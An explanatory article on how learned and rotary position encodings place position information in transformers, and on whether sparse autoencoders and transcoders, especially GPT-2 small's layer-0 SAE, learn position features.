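# Position features in sparse dictionaries under learned and rotary position encodings

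## How position enters a transformer and what a dictionary sees

A transformer language model takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each token, a probability for every token that could come next. That prediction depends heavily on word order, but attention, the operation that carries information from one token to another, is by itself nearly insensitive to order, so designers must supply each token's position separately. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, adds a trained vector for each position to the input. Most current models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, apply position inside attention using a method called rotary encoding.

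The choice of position encoding matters for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. Researchers there often describe a model's activations, the vectors it computes on the way to its prediction, with a sparse dictionary, which is a learned set of directions with only a few active at once. Dictionaries trained on GPT-2 contain units that respond to a token's position. In a rotary model, the source of such units is much less obvious. It depends on which vectors position information reaches in each design and which vectors the dictionary takes as input.

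### The residual stream and attention

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A model starts with a trained vector for each token, called the token embedding. This embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), feed-forward networks that work on each position separately. Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Models also normalise their vectors, but GPT-2 does this inside each block, to the copy of the stream that a layer reads, and doesn't normalise the stream itself until the end (*simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*).

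Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect single coordinates of the stream to be meaningful, and researchers who want meaningful parts have to look for directions.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has a query–key side, which settles where to look, and a value–output side, which settles what to copy. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three trained matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query–key score for token $i$ attending to token $j$ is

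$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(s_{ij'})}.$$

The head adds $W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$, where $W_O$ is a fourth trained matrix. The weights $a_{ij}$ depend only on the differences between a query's scores, so adding the same number to all of those scores doesn't change the weights. A token with a high score may therefore get little attention if another token scores even higher.

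The sums stop at $j = i$ because of the causal mask, the rule that a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Shortformer* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2020) explains that the mask lets a model make a prediction at every position in a single pass, without any prediction drawing on later tokens. Because of the mask, the first token can attend only to itself, while the hundredth can attend to a hundred tokens. Many models place a special BOS ("beginning of sequence") token at the start of every input, and TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, does this by default. The first position then holds the same token in every text.

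In these formulas, only the mask depends on token order. If a model has a single attention layer and no position encoding, shuffling the tokens before the last one doesn't change the prediction at the last token. Each attention score moves with the token it belongs to, so the weighted sum stays the same. The model's predictions after "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would differ only because the last words differ.

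### Three ways to supply position

GPT-2 uses a learned position embedding, a trained vector $p_i$ for each absolute position, which it adds to the token embedding at the input:

$$x_i = e(t_i) + p_i,$$

with $e(t_i)$ the embedding of the token $t_i$. After this one addition the model treats the sum like any other vector. Queries and keys contain a contribution from position, and so do the values that heads copy and the inputs of the MLPs.

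Press and colleagues objected to this arrangement because they wanted a model to store its computed vectors for one stretch of text and reuse them while processing the next. If those vectors included position, a token from the end of one stretch would carry the wrong position when it served as context for the start of another. They therefore left position out of the input and added it at each layer to the vectors from which the model computes queries and keys, so that $q_i = W_Q(x_i + p_i)$ and $k_j = W_K(x_j + p_j)$, while the value stays $v_j = W_V x_j$. A head writes a weighted sum of values to the stream, and the values have no position vector in them. Press and colleagues note that the outputs therefore contain no *explicit* positional information, but can still depend on position because it helps set the attention weights.

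Shortformer used sinusoidal position vectors, which are fixed waves of different lengths, and did not test trained ones. Interpretability researchers have made some use of the version with trained vectors. TransformerLens offers it as "shortformer" in its configuration file, *HookedTransformerConfig.py*, alongside "standard" for the GPT-2 design and "rotary". Elhage and colleagues used a similar mechanism in the small models they analyzed.

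Rotary encoding (RoPE) also confines position to queries and keys, but it rotates them where the Shortformer design adds something to them. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) gives the recipe. Group the $d$ coordinates of a query or key into pairs and treat each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position $i$, turn pair number $\ell$ by the angle $i\,\theta_\ell$, where

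$$\theta_\ell = b^{-2\ell/d}, \qquad \ell = 0, 1, \dots, d/2 - 1,$$

and $b$ is a constant called the base. The first pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle in a little over six tokens. Later pairs turn more slowly: with $b = 10{,}000$ and $d = 128$, the last one needs about 54,000 tokens for a full circle. The fast pairs can thus distinguish neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones can register coarse distance.

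The rotation leaves the length of each vector unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on position only through the offset $i - j$, the distance in tokens from the attended token to the attending token. Tokens 7 and 5 therefore get the same score as tokens 107 and 105 if both pairs have the same unrotated query and key. Some models rotate only part of each query and key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the score is then a sum over the rotated pairs plus a sum over the remaining coordinates, and that the second sum matches content regardless of distance.

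Nothing else in the model changes. *Translution* (2025) lists the steps: the input is the bare token embedding, the rotation acts on queries and keys, and the values are unchanged. In software, TransformerLens creates a component for position vectors only if the model is not rotary.

| Design | Query and key | Value and MLP input | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position embedding | contain $p_i$, through the stream | contain $p_i$, through the stream | GPT-2, GPT-3 |
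| Shortformer | contain $p_i$, which each layer adds afresh | no position vector | Shortformer, some small research models |
| Rotary encoding | rotated by angles proportional to $i$ | no position vector | Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen |

Rotary encoding is now the usual choice. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* calls it the most common strategy for both standard multi-head attention and grouped-query attention, a variant that saves memory by having several heads share their keys and values. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of modern transformers for language, images and 3D data. Interpretability researchers still often study GPT-2 because it is small and public, so a good part of what they know about position inside language models comes from learned position encoding,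 which newer models have mostly given up.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A dictionary is an attempt to find the meaningful directions in a model's activations. It is based on the guess that a network represents many more concepts than its vectors have coordinates, which is possible because only a few concepts apply to any one token. If so, a suitable description has more directions than coordinates and uses only a few directions for each token.

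A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a description by reconstructing an activation from a few active features, where a feature is one unit of the dictionary together with its direction. In the notation of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an encoder computes how active each feature is and a decoder rebuilds the activation $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

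The function $\sigma$ sets small or negative entries to zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on activity. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used the sum of the feature activations as that penalty. Other SAEs get sparsity from the choice of $\sigma$, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest entries. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion activations from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. The method works for any activation, however. Sun and colleagues study SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, including some applied to its residual stream.

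Position fits somewhat poorly with sparsity because every token has a position, while most concepts are absent from most tokens. To represent position, a dictionary can learn either a few features that are active over long stretches of text or many features that each cover a narrow band of positions. The first kind would count as dense features, which Sun and colleagues define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Both kinds are position features because their activation depends on where a token is rather than which token it is.

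A transcoder has the same two-part form as an SAE, but it reads an MLP layer's input and learns to predict that layer's output. Its features therefore stand for steps in a computation rather than parts of a state. An SAE on the residual stream has to account for anything large in the stream, whether or not later layers use it. A transcoder can predict its MLP's output without learning a position direction that the MLP doesn't use. Finding no position features in a transcoder would therefore be weaker evidence that the stream contains no position information than finding none in an SAE.

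Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ the feature activations there and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the predicted MLP output,

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'},$$

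where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. They trained versions with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Both kinds of transcoder read and write within a single token position, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, stress. Anything that passes between positions has to go through the model's own attention heads.

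### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues use these features to draw a graph of how a model arrived at one particular output. They run the model on a prompt and record the attention weights and the normalisation factors. Then they put the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs and add the leftover error back at each point, so that the substitute reproduces the original activations exactly. With the recorded attention weights and normalisation factors held constant, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

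$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between the two, both directly along the residual stream and through the value–output sides of heads. These contributions are the edges of the graph. Since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, a pruning step then discards the nodes with little influence on the output. circuit-tracer, an open-source tool, builds such graphs for any model that has trained transcoders.

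Elhage and colleagues had earlier proposed holding attention constant as a thought experiment. They suggested running a model once to collect its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns fixed. In a model without MLPs, this makes the output a linear function of the tokens. Because it holds attention fixed, a frozen-attention attribution graph shows what a head carried from one token to another but not why the head attended there.

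### Why it matters where position is

In GPT-2 the position vector $p_i$ is one of the terms summed in the residual stream, so a dictionary that reads the stream can learn directions for it. In a rotary model, position enters directly only through the product of a query with a key. SAEs and transcoders on the residual stream don't take that product as input, so they seem to have no directly encoded position to learn. Elhage and colleagues remark that rotary encoding, like their own mechanism, does not put positional information into the stream. The caution in Press and colleagues' wording also applies here, because position may still reach the stream indirectly. Heads whose weights depend on position write their results into it, and the causal mask gives early and late tokens different amounts of text to draw on. Finding out whether position reaches the stream this way, and in a form a dictionary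 would pick up, takes both derivation and experiment.

The answer matters for much practical work because some heads use position-driven attention, in which the pattern depends on where tokens are rather than what they are. The standard example is the previous-token head, which attends mainly to the token at offset 1. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". Their graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why any head attended to that token. They write that in many cases this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless". The usual explanation is that a previous-token head had earlier copied information about "Aunt" onto "Sally", and a later head used this to find the name that follows "Aunt". The first step relies on position-driven attention,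 which is taken as given in the graph.

Kamath and colleagues try to close this gap with query–key attribution. The attention score is a product of two linear functions of the residual stream, so if features describe the stream at both tokens, multiplying out the product attributes the score to pairs of features. Some terms also involve reconstruction errors or a constant component, the part of a query or key that is the same for every token. For a previous-token head in GPT-2, the list of pairs might include a feature for position 41 on the query side and one for position 40 on the key side, which would explain why the head attended to that token. In a rotary model, the rotation alters the product itself, and Kamath and colleagues note that the scores then reflect positional information that is not in the residual stream. The list for a rotary previous-token head could therefore be complete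 without containing any position features.

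## What can be derived from the two architectures

The input to the first attention layer follows directly from the formulas for the two encodings. The input to deeper layers is harder to derive because it includes the output of earlier attention layers, which the formulas limit but do not fully determine.

### Four terms in a GPT-2 score

In GPT-2 the first attention layer reads $x_i = e_i + p_i$, where $e_i$ is short for the token embedding $e(t_i)$. Leave normalisation and biases aside for now and write $M = W_Q^\top W_K$. The query–key score then multiplies out to

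$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\Big(\underbrace{e_i^\top M e_j}_{\text{token–token}} + \underbrace{e_i^\top M p_j}_{\text{token–position}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top M e_j}_{\text{position–token}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top M p_j}_{\text{position–position}}\Big).$$

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) give this expansion in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. Ke, He and Liu (2020) had earlier used it in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* to question whether a model should add word and position embeddings at all.

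The token–token term matches content regardless of position. The token–position term lets a particular token attend to a particular position, and the position–token term lets a particular position attend to certain tokens. The position–position term is a fixed table with one entry for each pair of positions, the same for every text. A head can act as a previous-token head if its entries for $j = i - 1$ are large. But the formula doesn't require the entries to depend only on the offset, so a head could attend one token back in the first hundred positions and two tokens back after that.

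Ke and colleagues plotted all four terms for BERT, which has learned position embeddings and no causal mask. The token–position and position–token terms looked nearly uniform, which suggests that BERT mostly matches words with words and positions with positions. The plots are at best weak evidence about GPT-2, because they cover a single batch of sentences and because BERT's training packs together sentences from different documents, which weakens any tie between a word and its position.

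A query bias $b_Q$ adds the terms $b_Q^\top W_K e_j$ and $b_Q^\top W_K p_j$ to the score. The second term depends only on the key's absolute position, so it shifts the score at each position by the same amount for every query. A key bias $b_K$ only adds terms that are the same for every key, which softmax cancels.

Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies to what attention reads, blurs the split. Its rule is

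$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta,$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear operations, so they act on $e_i$ and $p_i$ separately, and $\beta$ behaves like another bias. The division does not separate, because $\sigma(x_i)$ depends on the sum of the two vectors. The position–position term becomes $p_i^\top M p_j / (\sigma_i \sigma_j)$ (with $\gamma$ and the mean absorbed into the vectors), so its size now depends on which tokens stand at the two positions. The factor $\sigma_i$ is common to all the keys that one query sees and merely sharpens or flattens the pattern. But $\sigma_j$ differs from key to key and can move attention between them. On any one text a researcher can record the values of $\sigma$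 and split the score exactly, but the position–position table is then no longer the same for every text. Kazemnejad and colleagues leave the normalisation out of their expansion.

After the first layer, the expansion also no longer cleanly separates position from content. The vector $p_i$ is still one of the terms in the stream, but heads have copied parts of other tokens' position vectors along with their values, and the MLP has combined position with content, so subtracting $p_i$ no longer removes all the position information.

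### Why a rotary score depends only on the offset

The rotary case needs only one fact about rotations. Let $R(i)$ be the matrix of the rotation at position $i$. On a single pair of coordinates it acts as

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos i\theta_\ell & -\sin i\theta_\ell \\ \sin i\theta_\ell & \cos i\theta_\ell \end{pmatrix}.$$

Transposing this matrix reverses the rotation, and two rotations in the same plane combine by adding their angles. Therefore $R(i)^\top R(j) = R(j - i)$, and the score is

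$$s_{ij} = \frac{\big(R(i)\, q_i\big)^\top \big(R(j)\, k_j\big)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{q_i^\top R(j-i)\, k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The two absolute positions have dropped out and only their difference is left. (Multiplying the last expression out gives a sum of cosines, one for each pair of coordinates.)

The score could still depend on absolute position if $q_i$ or $k_j$ contained information about it. In the first layer neither does, because the residual stream there is just the token embedding, so $q_i = W_Q\, e(t_i)$ depends only on the token at position $i$. Normalisation doesn't change this, since it is a function of the same vector.

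A dictionary trained on this input receives one fixed vector for each vocabulary entry. Whatever the encoder computes, a feature's activation depends only on the token, so the dictionary can't have position features. This holds exactly, however the dictionary is trained. Some features may still look positional. A feature for the BOS token is active only at the first position, and a feature for a word that usually opens a letter will be active mostly near the start. Both respond to the token and would respond the same way if it appeared elsewhere.

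However, the guarantee covers very little of the model. In models whose blocks apply attention before the MLP, even the first MLP receives a residual stream that attention has already changed.

### How the causal mask brings position back

The rotation constrains the scores, but softmax then divides by a sum over all the tokens that the query can see. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, write out the consequence. Suppose a head's score is purely a function of the offset, $s_{ij} = f(i-j)$, and count positions from zero. Then

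$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp f(i-j)}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{\delta=0}^{i} \exp f(\delta).$$

The numerator depends only on the offset, but $Z_i$ has $i + 1$ terms, so the weight also depends on the absolute position of the query. How quickly this dependence fades varies by head. If the score falls by 1 with each token of distance, $Z_i$ is within 1% of its limit by the fifth token, and after that the weight for a given offset is nearly the same at every position. If the head scores all tokens equally, $Z_i = i + 1$ and the weights keep shrinking throughout the text. Heads that spread their attention widely are therefore more likely sources of absolute position than strongly local heads.

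Attention weights that vary with position can add positional information to the residual stream only if the visible tokens' value vectors are not all the same. The weights sum to one, so if every visible token had the same value vector $v$, the head would output $v$ at every position. BOS is the obvious candidate for a token with a different value vector because it is always present and always first.

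Take a head that gives BOS a score of $\ln 10$ and every other token a score of 0. At position $i$ there are $i$ other visible tokens, counting the current one, so the weight on BOS is

$$w_i = \frac{10}{10 + i}.$$

| Position $i$ | Weight on BOS | Change at the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.024 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

If the values of the other tokens average out to roughly some vector $\mu$, the head writes

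$$W_O\big(\mu + w_i\,(v_{\text{BOS}} - \mu)\big)$$

to the stream. As $i$ grows, this output moves along one fixed direction, from near the BOS value towards the average of everything else. A constant score for BOS is compatible with rotary encoding if the head relies on the slowly turning pairs of coordinates. With a base of 10,000 and a head dimension of 128, the slowest pair turns by only about 0.6 degrees over 90 tokens.

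The position signal is less precise late in a text because, in practice, the values of the other tokens do not average out exactly. Suppose each value deviates independently from $\mu$ along this direction by a tenth of the distance between $\mu$ and the BOS value. At position 10, the noise in the output is about 0.016, which is smaller than the step of 0.024 to the next position. At position 90, the noise is about 0.009 and the step is 0.001, so a later layer could locate the token only to within about ten positions.

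The shape of the signal also limits which features a dictionary can find. Along a single line, an SAE feature with a fixed threshold can pick out all the tokens before or after a certain position, but not a band in the middle. For example, a threshold at $w_i = 0.5$ gives a feature that is active for the first nine tokens after BOS. A band requires at least two heads, or an MLP. If a second head scores BOS at $\ln 100$, the difference between the two heads' BOS weights peaks around position 32, but it stays above half its maximum from about position 4 to about position 230. In GPT-2, training can set the vector for each position separately, so positions 900 and 901 can be as easy to tell apart as positions 9 and 10.

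### Theorems about recovering position

Most of the formal work on this concerns models with no position encoding, where position information can come only from the causal mask. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram et al., 2022) conjectures that such a model learns how many tokens each position can attend to, and so approximates absolute position. The paper supports this conjecture with experiments but does not prove it.

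Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer can do it. Their proof builds the weights explicitly:

1. Every token embedding has a 1 in its first coordinate. The second coordinate is 1 for BOS and 0 for all other tokens, and the third is 0.
2. The key matrix reads only the first coordinate, so all keys are identical and the head spreads its attention evenly. Counting BOS as position 1, the token at position $t$ gives weight $1/t$ to each visible token.
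3. The value matrix reads the second coordinate, so only BOS contributes. The head outputs $1/t$ and writes it to the third coordinate.
4. The MLP, if it is wide enough, turns $1/t$ into $t$.

This is the BOS-weight example with a score of 0 for BOS instead of $\ln 10$. The proof allows any query matrix, including the zero matrix. A zero query stays zero under rotation and gives equal scores at every offset, so the construction works unchanged in a rotary model. Kazemnejad and colleagues state it only for models without position encoding.

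A second theorem shows that later layers can turn absolute positions back into offsets. If the stream at each position $t$ contains $t$, a head can form a query with the entries $(1, -t)$ and, at position $j$, a key with the entries $(j, 1)$. The dot product of these entries is $j - t$, the negative of the offset, and it adds to the contribution of content from the other coordinates.

These results show only that suitable weights exist, and those weights may be extreme. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that a code of the form $1/t$ is weaker than position vectors, because telling neighbouring positions apart requires parameters that grow rapidly with $t$. The difference between $1/t$ and $1/(t+1)$ is about 0.0001 at position 100 and about 0.000001 at position 1,000.

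The construction also depends on BOS. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *StableMask*, consider a text that consists of one repeated token and has no BOS. All value vectors are then equal, so each head outputs the same vector at every position, and the MLPs get identical inputs and give identical outputs. The same holds at each layer, so the model's output cannot depend on position, with or without rotary encoding. They trained models with 160 million parameters on tasks of this kind. When the task was to number the positions in a row of zeros, a model with learned position embeddings reached 96.7% accuracy and a rotary model 25.3%. When the task was to alternate between outputting 1 and 2, the figures were 97.6% and 43.1%, and a model that gives the same output everywhere can reach at most 50%.

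Yin and colleagues prove a theorem in which the first layer recovers absolute position without BOS, but it applies to a modified mask. Their method fills the masked slots with extra scores before softmax and discards the weights on those slots after it. The weights on the real tokens then sum to less than one. In the proof's construction, this sum increases with position, so even identical tokens produce different outputs at different positions. Ordinary rotary models lack this mechanism, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

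Real text lies between these cases, since its tokens differ even when there is no BOS. The causal mask also makes the first position special, whatever its token. As Ruscio and colleagues note, the first token attends only to itself in every layer, so its activation at any depth is a fixed function of its embedding. If that token is BOS, the activation is the same in every text and later heads can use it as a constant reference, but otherwise it changes with the opening token.

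Another position effect arises without a special token. According to *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024), a 2023 proof shows that in a freshly initialised model without position encoding, the variance of the hidden vectors falls as position increases. This happens because later positions average over more tokens, and a mean over many tokens varies less than a mean over a few. Since position here affects the spread of the vectors rather than their place along one direction, it would be harder for a dictionary to express as a feature.

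### A bias toward early tokens

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt that the causal mask supplies a complete position code. They track how much each input token contributes, directly or through intermediate tokens, to the vector at a given position. Under a causal mask, early tokens have more routes forward than late ones. Through six layers, there are 3,003 routes from a token to the one ten places after it. Wu and colleagues prove that, as layers are added, the first token's share of the total contribution approaches one exponentially, whatever the content.

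A related result holds for rotary encoding in the simplified case where a head uses only the slowest pair of coordinates. Each layer then gives slightly more weight to nearby tokens, but the growing number of routes favours distant ones, and the balance moves towards the start of the text with depth. The theorems describe networks of attention layers alone, with no MLPs or residual stream. A real model adds each layer's output to the residual stream, which keeps a token's own embedding in the sum, so the first token should not be expected to take over completely. The bias may well still be towards the start of the text.

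Wu and colleagues also tested directly whether the causal mask can provide a full position code. Their networks were given eight labelled items, then a query item whose label they had to find among the eight. In the training data, the correct label always belonged to the first or last item. Two-layer networks with sinusoidal or rotary encoding learned to favour both ends, while those with only the causal mask learned to favour the first item but not the last. They argue that a model able to simulate a position encoding should have learned to favour both, and conclude that the mask provides a bias toward early positions.

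The theorem of Kazemnejad and colleagues is about what some choice of weights can do, so this experiment doesn't contradict it. The experiment is also a somewhat unfavourable test of the theorem, because the networks can't use the construction in the proof. Their sequences have no BOS token, and they have no MLP between attention layers to turn $1/t$ into a position. The experiment does show that training on a task that rewards knowledge of late positions doesn't automatically produce that knowledge. This agrees with the BOS-weight example, where late positions are harder to distinguish than early ones.

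### What trained models do with the option

The best evidence that trained models recover position from the mask comes from Haviv and colleagues. They trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 1,024-token stretches of text. The model without position encoding reached a perplexity of 13.10 (lower is better), against 13.05 with learned position embeddings. They then trained small networks, called probes, to predict a token's position from its vector at each layer. In the model without encoding, the first-layer probe did no better than chance, but within four layers the vectors contained clear information about position. By the middle of the network, the probe was about as accurate as on the model with learned embeddings. Its predictions were accurate early in the text and less precise later, as expected if the model uses the BOS weight, which changes less from one position to the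 next as the text goes on.

Models trained without a position encoding seem to get position information from the causal mask. When Haviv and colleagues trained a model with no causal mask to fill in missing words, removing the position encoding raised its perplexity from about 4 to 147.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained smaller models, with about 107 million parameters, on tasks such as copying and addition, and compared the attention patterns of models with different position encodings. The patterns of the model without an encoding were most similar to those of the model with T5's scheme, which adds a learned number to the attention score for each distance, and least similar to those of the models with absolute and rotary encodings. The model without an encoding may therefore use distances more than absolute positions. This finding is compatible with the probing results, because we can't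 tell what the residual stream contains from similarities between attention patterns.

Neither result transfers directly to rotary models. A model without position encoding has to build position out of the mask, because it has no other way to represent word order. A rotary model gets offsets in every layer, so it is under much less pressure to learn this construction. Haviv and colleagues also probed a model with ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score and, like rotary encoding, adds no position vector to the stream. The model without any encoding appeared to contain more absolute position information than the ALiBi model. This could be because the ALiBi model needed it less, or because the distance penalty makes $Z_i$ settle quickly and so removes much of the signal.

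Rotary encoding imposes no such fixed penalty, so heads can still be diffuse. Ruscio and colleagues detect absolute position in the attention scores of trained rotary models, mostly within the first 25 tokens. The probes of Haviv and colleagues are also more flexible than a dictionary, because a two-layer network can recover position from a curved or scattered arrangement of vectors, whereas an SAE feature needs a direction along which position stands out from everything else in the stream.

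## Dictionaries trained on GPT-2-style models

GPT-2 small is the easiest model in which to look for position features. The residual stream at the input of its first layer is $e(t) + p_i$, the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, and the published weights include both. Researchers therefore know the correct decomposition and can check how well a dictionary trained on that input separates the two embeddings.

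### About fifty features for position

Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, published twelve SAEs, one for each layer of the model. According to the download page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, they were trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text. The SAE at the input of layer 0 has 24,576 features. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lists its training context as 128 tokens, although GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024. The training code for reviving inactive features had a bug, but Bloom's follow-up tests suggested that the SAEs were still quite good. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls them the de facto reference release for GPT-2 small, so their limits affect a good deal of later work.

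Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, examined the layer-0 SAE over a few days and wrote up the results as an informal note. Every input to this SAE is the sum of one token embedding and one position vector, so they could feed it all the combinations instead of a sample of text. With about 50,000 tokens and 128 positions, that makes some 6.4 million inputs. They then gave each feature $k$ a position score,

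$$S_k = \max_i \ \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\ f_k\big(e(t) + p_i\big),$$

where $f_k$ is the feature's activation. In words, they averaged the activation over all tokens at each position and took the largest of these averages. A feature for a single word scores close to zero, because it is inactive for nearly every token.

The scores fell off quickly, and only about 50 of the 24,576 features seemed to be positional, though the exact count depends on the cutoff. A high score alone doesn't prove that a feature is positional, since a feature that was active on every token at every position would also score highly. But Chughtai and Lau also plotted the activations, and the top features varied a lot with position and very little with the token.

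They also tested whether each feature responds to only one of the two parts. Their hypothesis was that every activation has the form

$$f_k\big(e(t) + p_i\big) = g_k(e(t)) + h_k(p_i),$$

with either $g_k$ or $h_k$ equal to zero for every input. The first version of the note called position features and token features "entirely disjoint", and the current version says they are "(almost) entirely" so.

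A split this clean requires some features to ignore position. The SAE computes $f_k = \text{ReLU}(u_k^\top e(t) + u_k^\top p_i + b_k)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $u_k$ is the feature's row in the encoder. For $f_k$ to ignore position, $u_k^\top p_i$ must be nearly the same for all $i$. This is possible because GPT-2's token embeddings and position vectors lie largely in different dimensions. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three of the 768 dimensions explain 90% of the variance among the position vectors, and a plot in the discussion below the post shows the token embeddings concentrated outside those three.

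The rest of the dictionary describes tokens. This fits the results of *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026), which examined 3.5 million features from five models and found that features for one vocabulary item and its variants concentrate in layer 0. Chughtai and Lau expected the separation between position and token features to break down deeper in the model, where attention mixes the two kinds of information.

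### The curve behind the ranges

Most of the position features cover a range of positions, and together the features span all 128. Each of the first few positions has one or more features specific to it, and these early features are also more strongly active.

Chughtai and Lau attribute the shortage of features to the similarity of neighbouring position vectors. Suppose two neighbours of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.99. A single feature pointing midway between them can reconstruct either one with a squared error of 0.5% of its squared length, so a second feature would gain very little. Keeping the two features separate would also be difficult, because the encoder would have to respond to one vector and not to another that is almost the same. If both features were active at both positions, each would add to the sparsity penalty. The first few position vectors are further apart,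 so separate features are more worthwhile there.

On this account, the number of position features should depend on the size of the dictionary. Chughtai and Lau expect it to grow predictably with size, and suggest position vectors as a test case for feature splitting, the tendency of a larger dictionary to divide one feature into several narrower ones. They did not train the other dictionaries needed to check this.

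The shape of the ranges comes from the arrangement of the position vectors. Yedidia plotted all of them except position 0, an outlier, in the three most important dimensions and got a helix. In suitable coordinates,

$$p_i \approx c + \big(r\cos \omega i,\ \ r \sin \omega i,\ \ h\, i\big),$$

with constants $c$, $r$, $\omega$ and $h$. Measured along any direction in the plane of the first two coordinates, the vectors trace a wave, $A\cos(\omega(i - i_0))$. This agrees with what Chughtai and Lau saw in the SAE. Before ReLU, the position features followed curves close to sine waves, and each rose above zero only once within the 128 positions. The threshold cuts off everything but the crest, which leaves a feature for a range of positions.

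A slow wave makes it hard for a feature to be active over only a narrow range of positions. GPT-2 small's helix makes roughly two turns over 1,024 positions, so one wave spans about 512 tokens. A feature with its threshold at 90% of the wave's height is active for about 37 tokens on either side of the crest. Raising the threshold to 99% reduces this to 11 or 12 tokens, but the crest then exceeds the threshold by only a tenth as much, so small contributions from the token embedding matter more.

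The slow helix alone therefore can't easily account for 50 features within 128 tokens, but its early end has more structure. In OpenAI's models, the plot looked frayed over roughly the first 100 positions, and when Yedidia left those out, the remaining vectors fitted three dimensions considerably better. The early vectors seem to use additional dimensions and are more widely spaced, which probably lets the SAE learn narrow features.

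Each entry in a list of ranges, such as "active around positions 40 to 50", may be accurate and easy to understand, but the list doesn't show that the features' directions lie along a curve, or how far apart they are. Chughtai and Lau make this criticism of their own results, and add that printing the whole decoder matrix wouldn't be an explanation either. They compare the problem to one involving features for points in time, which other researchers had found lying on a circle in language models.

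Moving back by $N$ tokens on a helix always means turning by the angle $\omega N$ and shifting a fixed distance along the axis. A commenter on Yedidia's post proposed that this lets a head attend a fixed number of tokens back without a separate rule for each position. If so, GPT-2 would have learned something close to the rotation built into rotary encoding. The helix alone does not establish that GPT-2's previous-token heads work this way.

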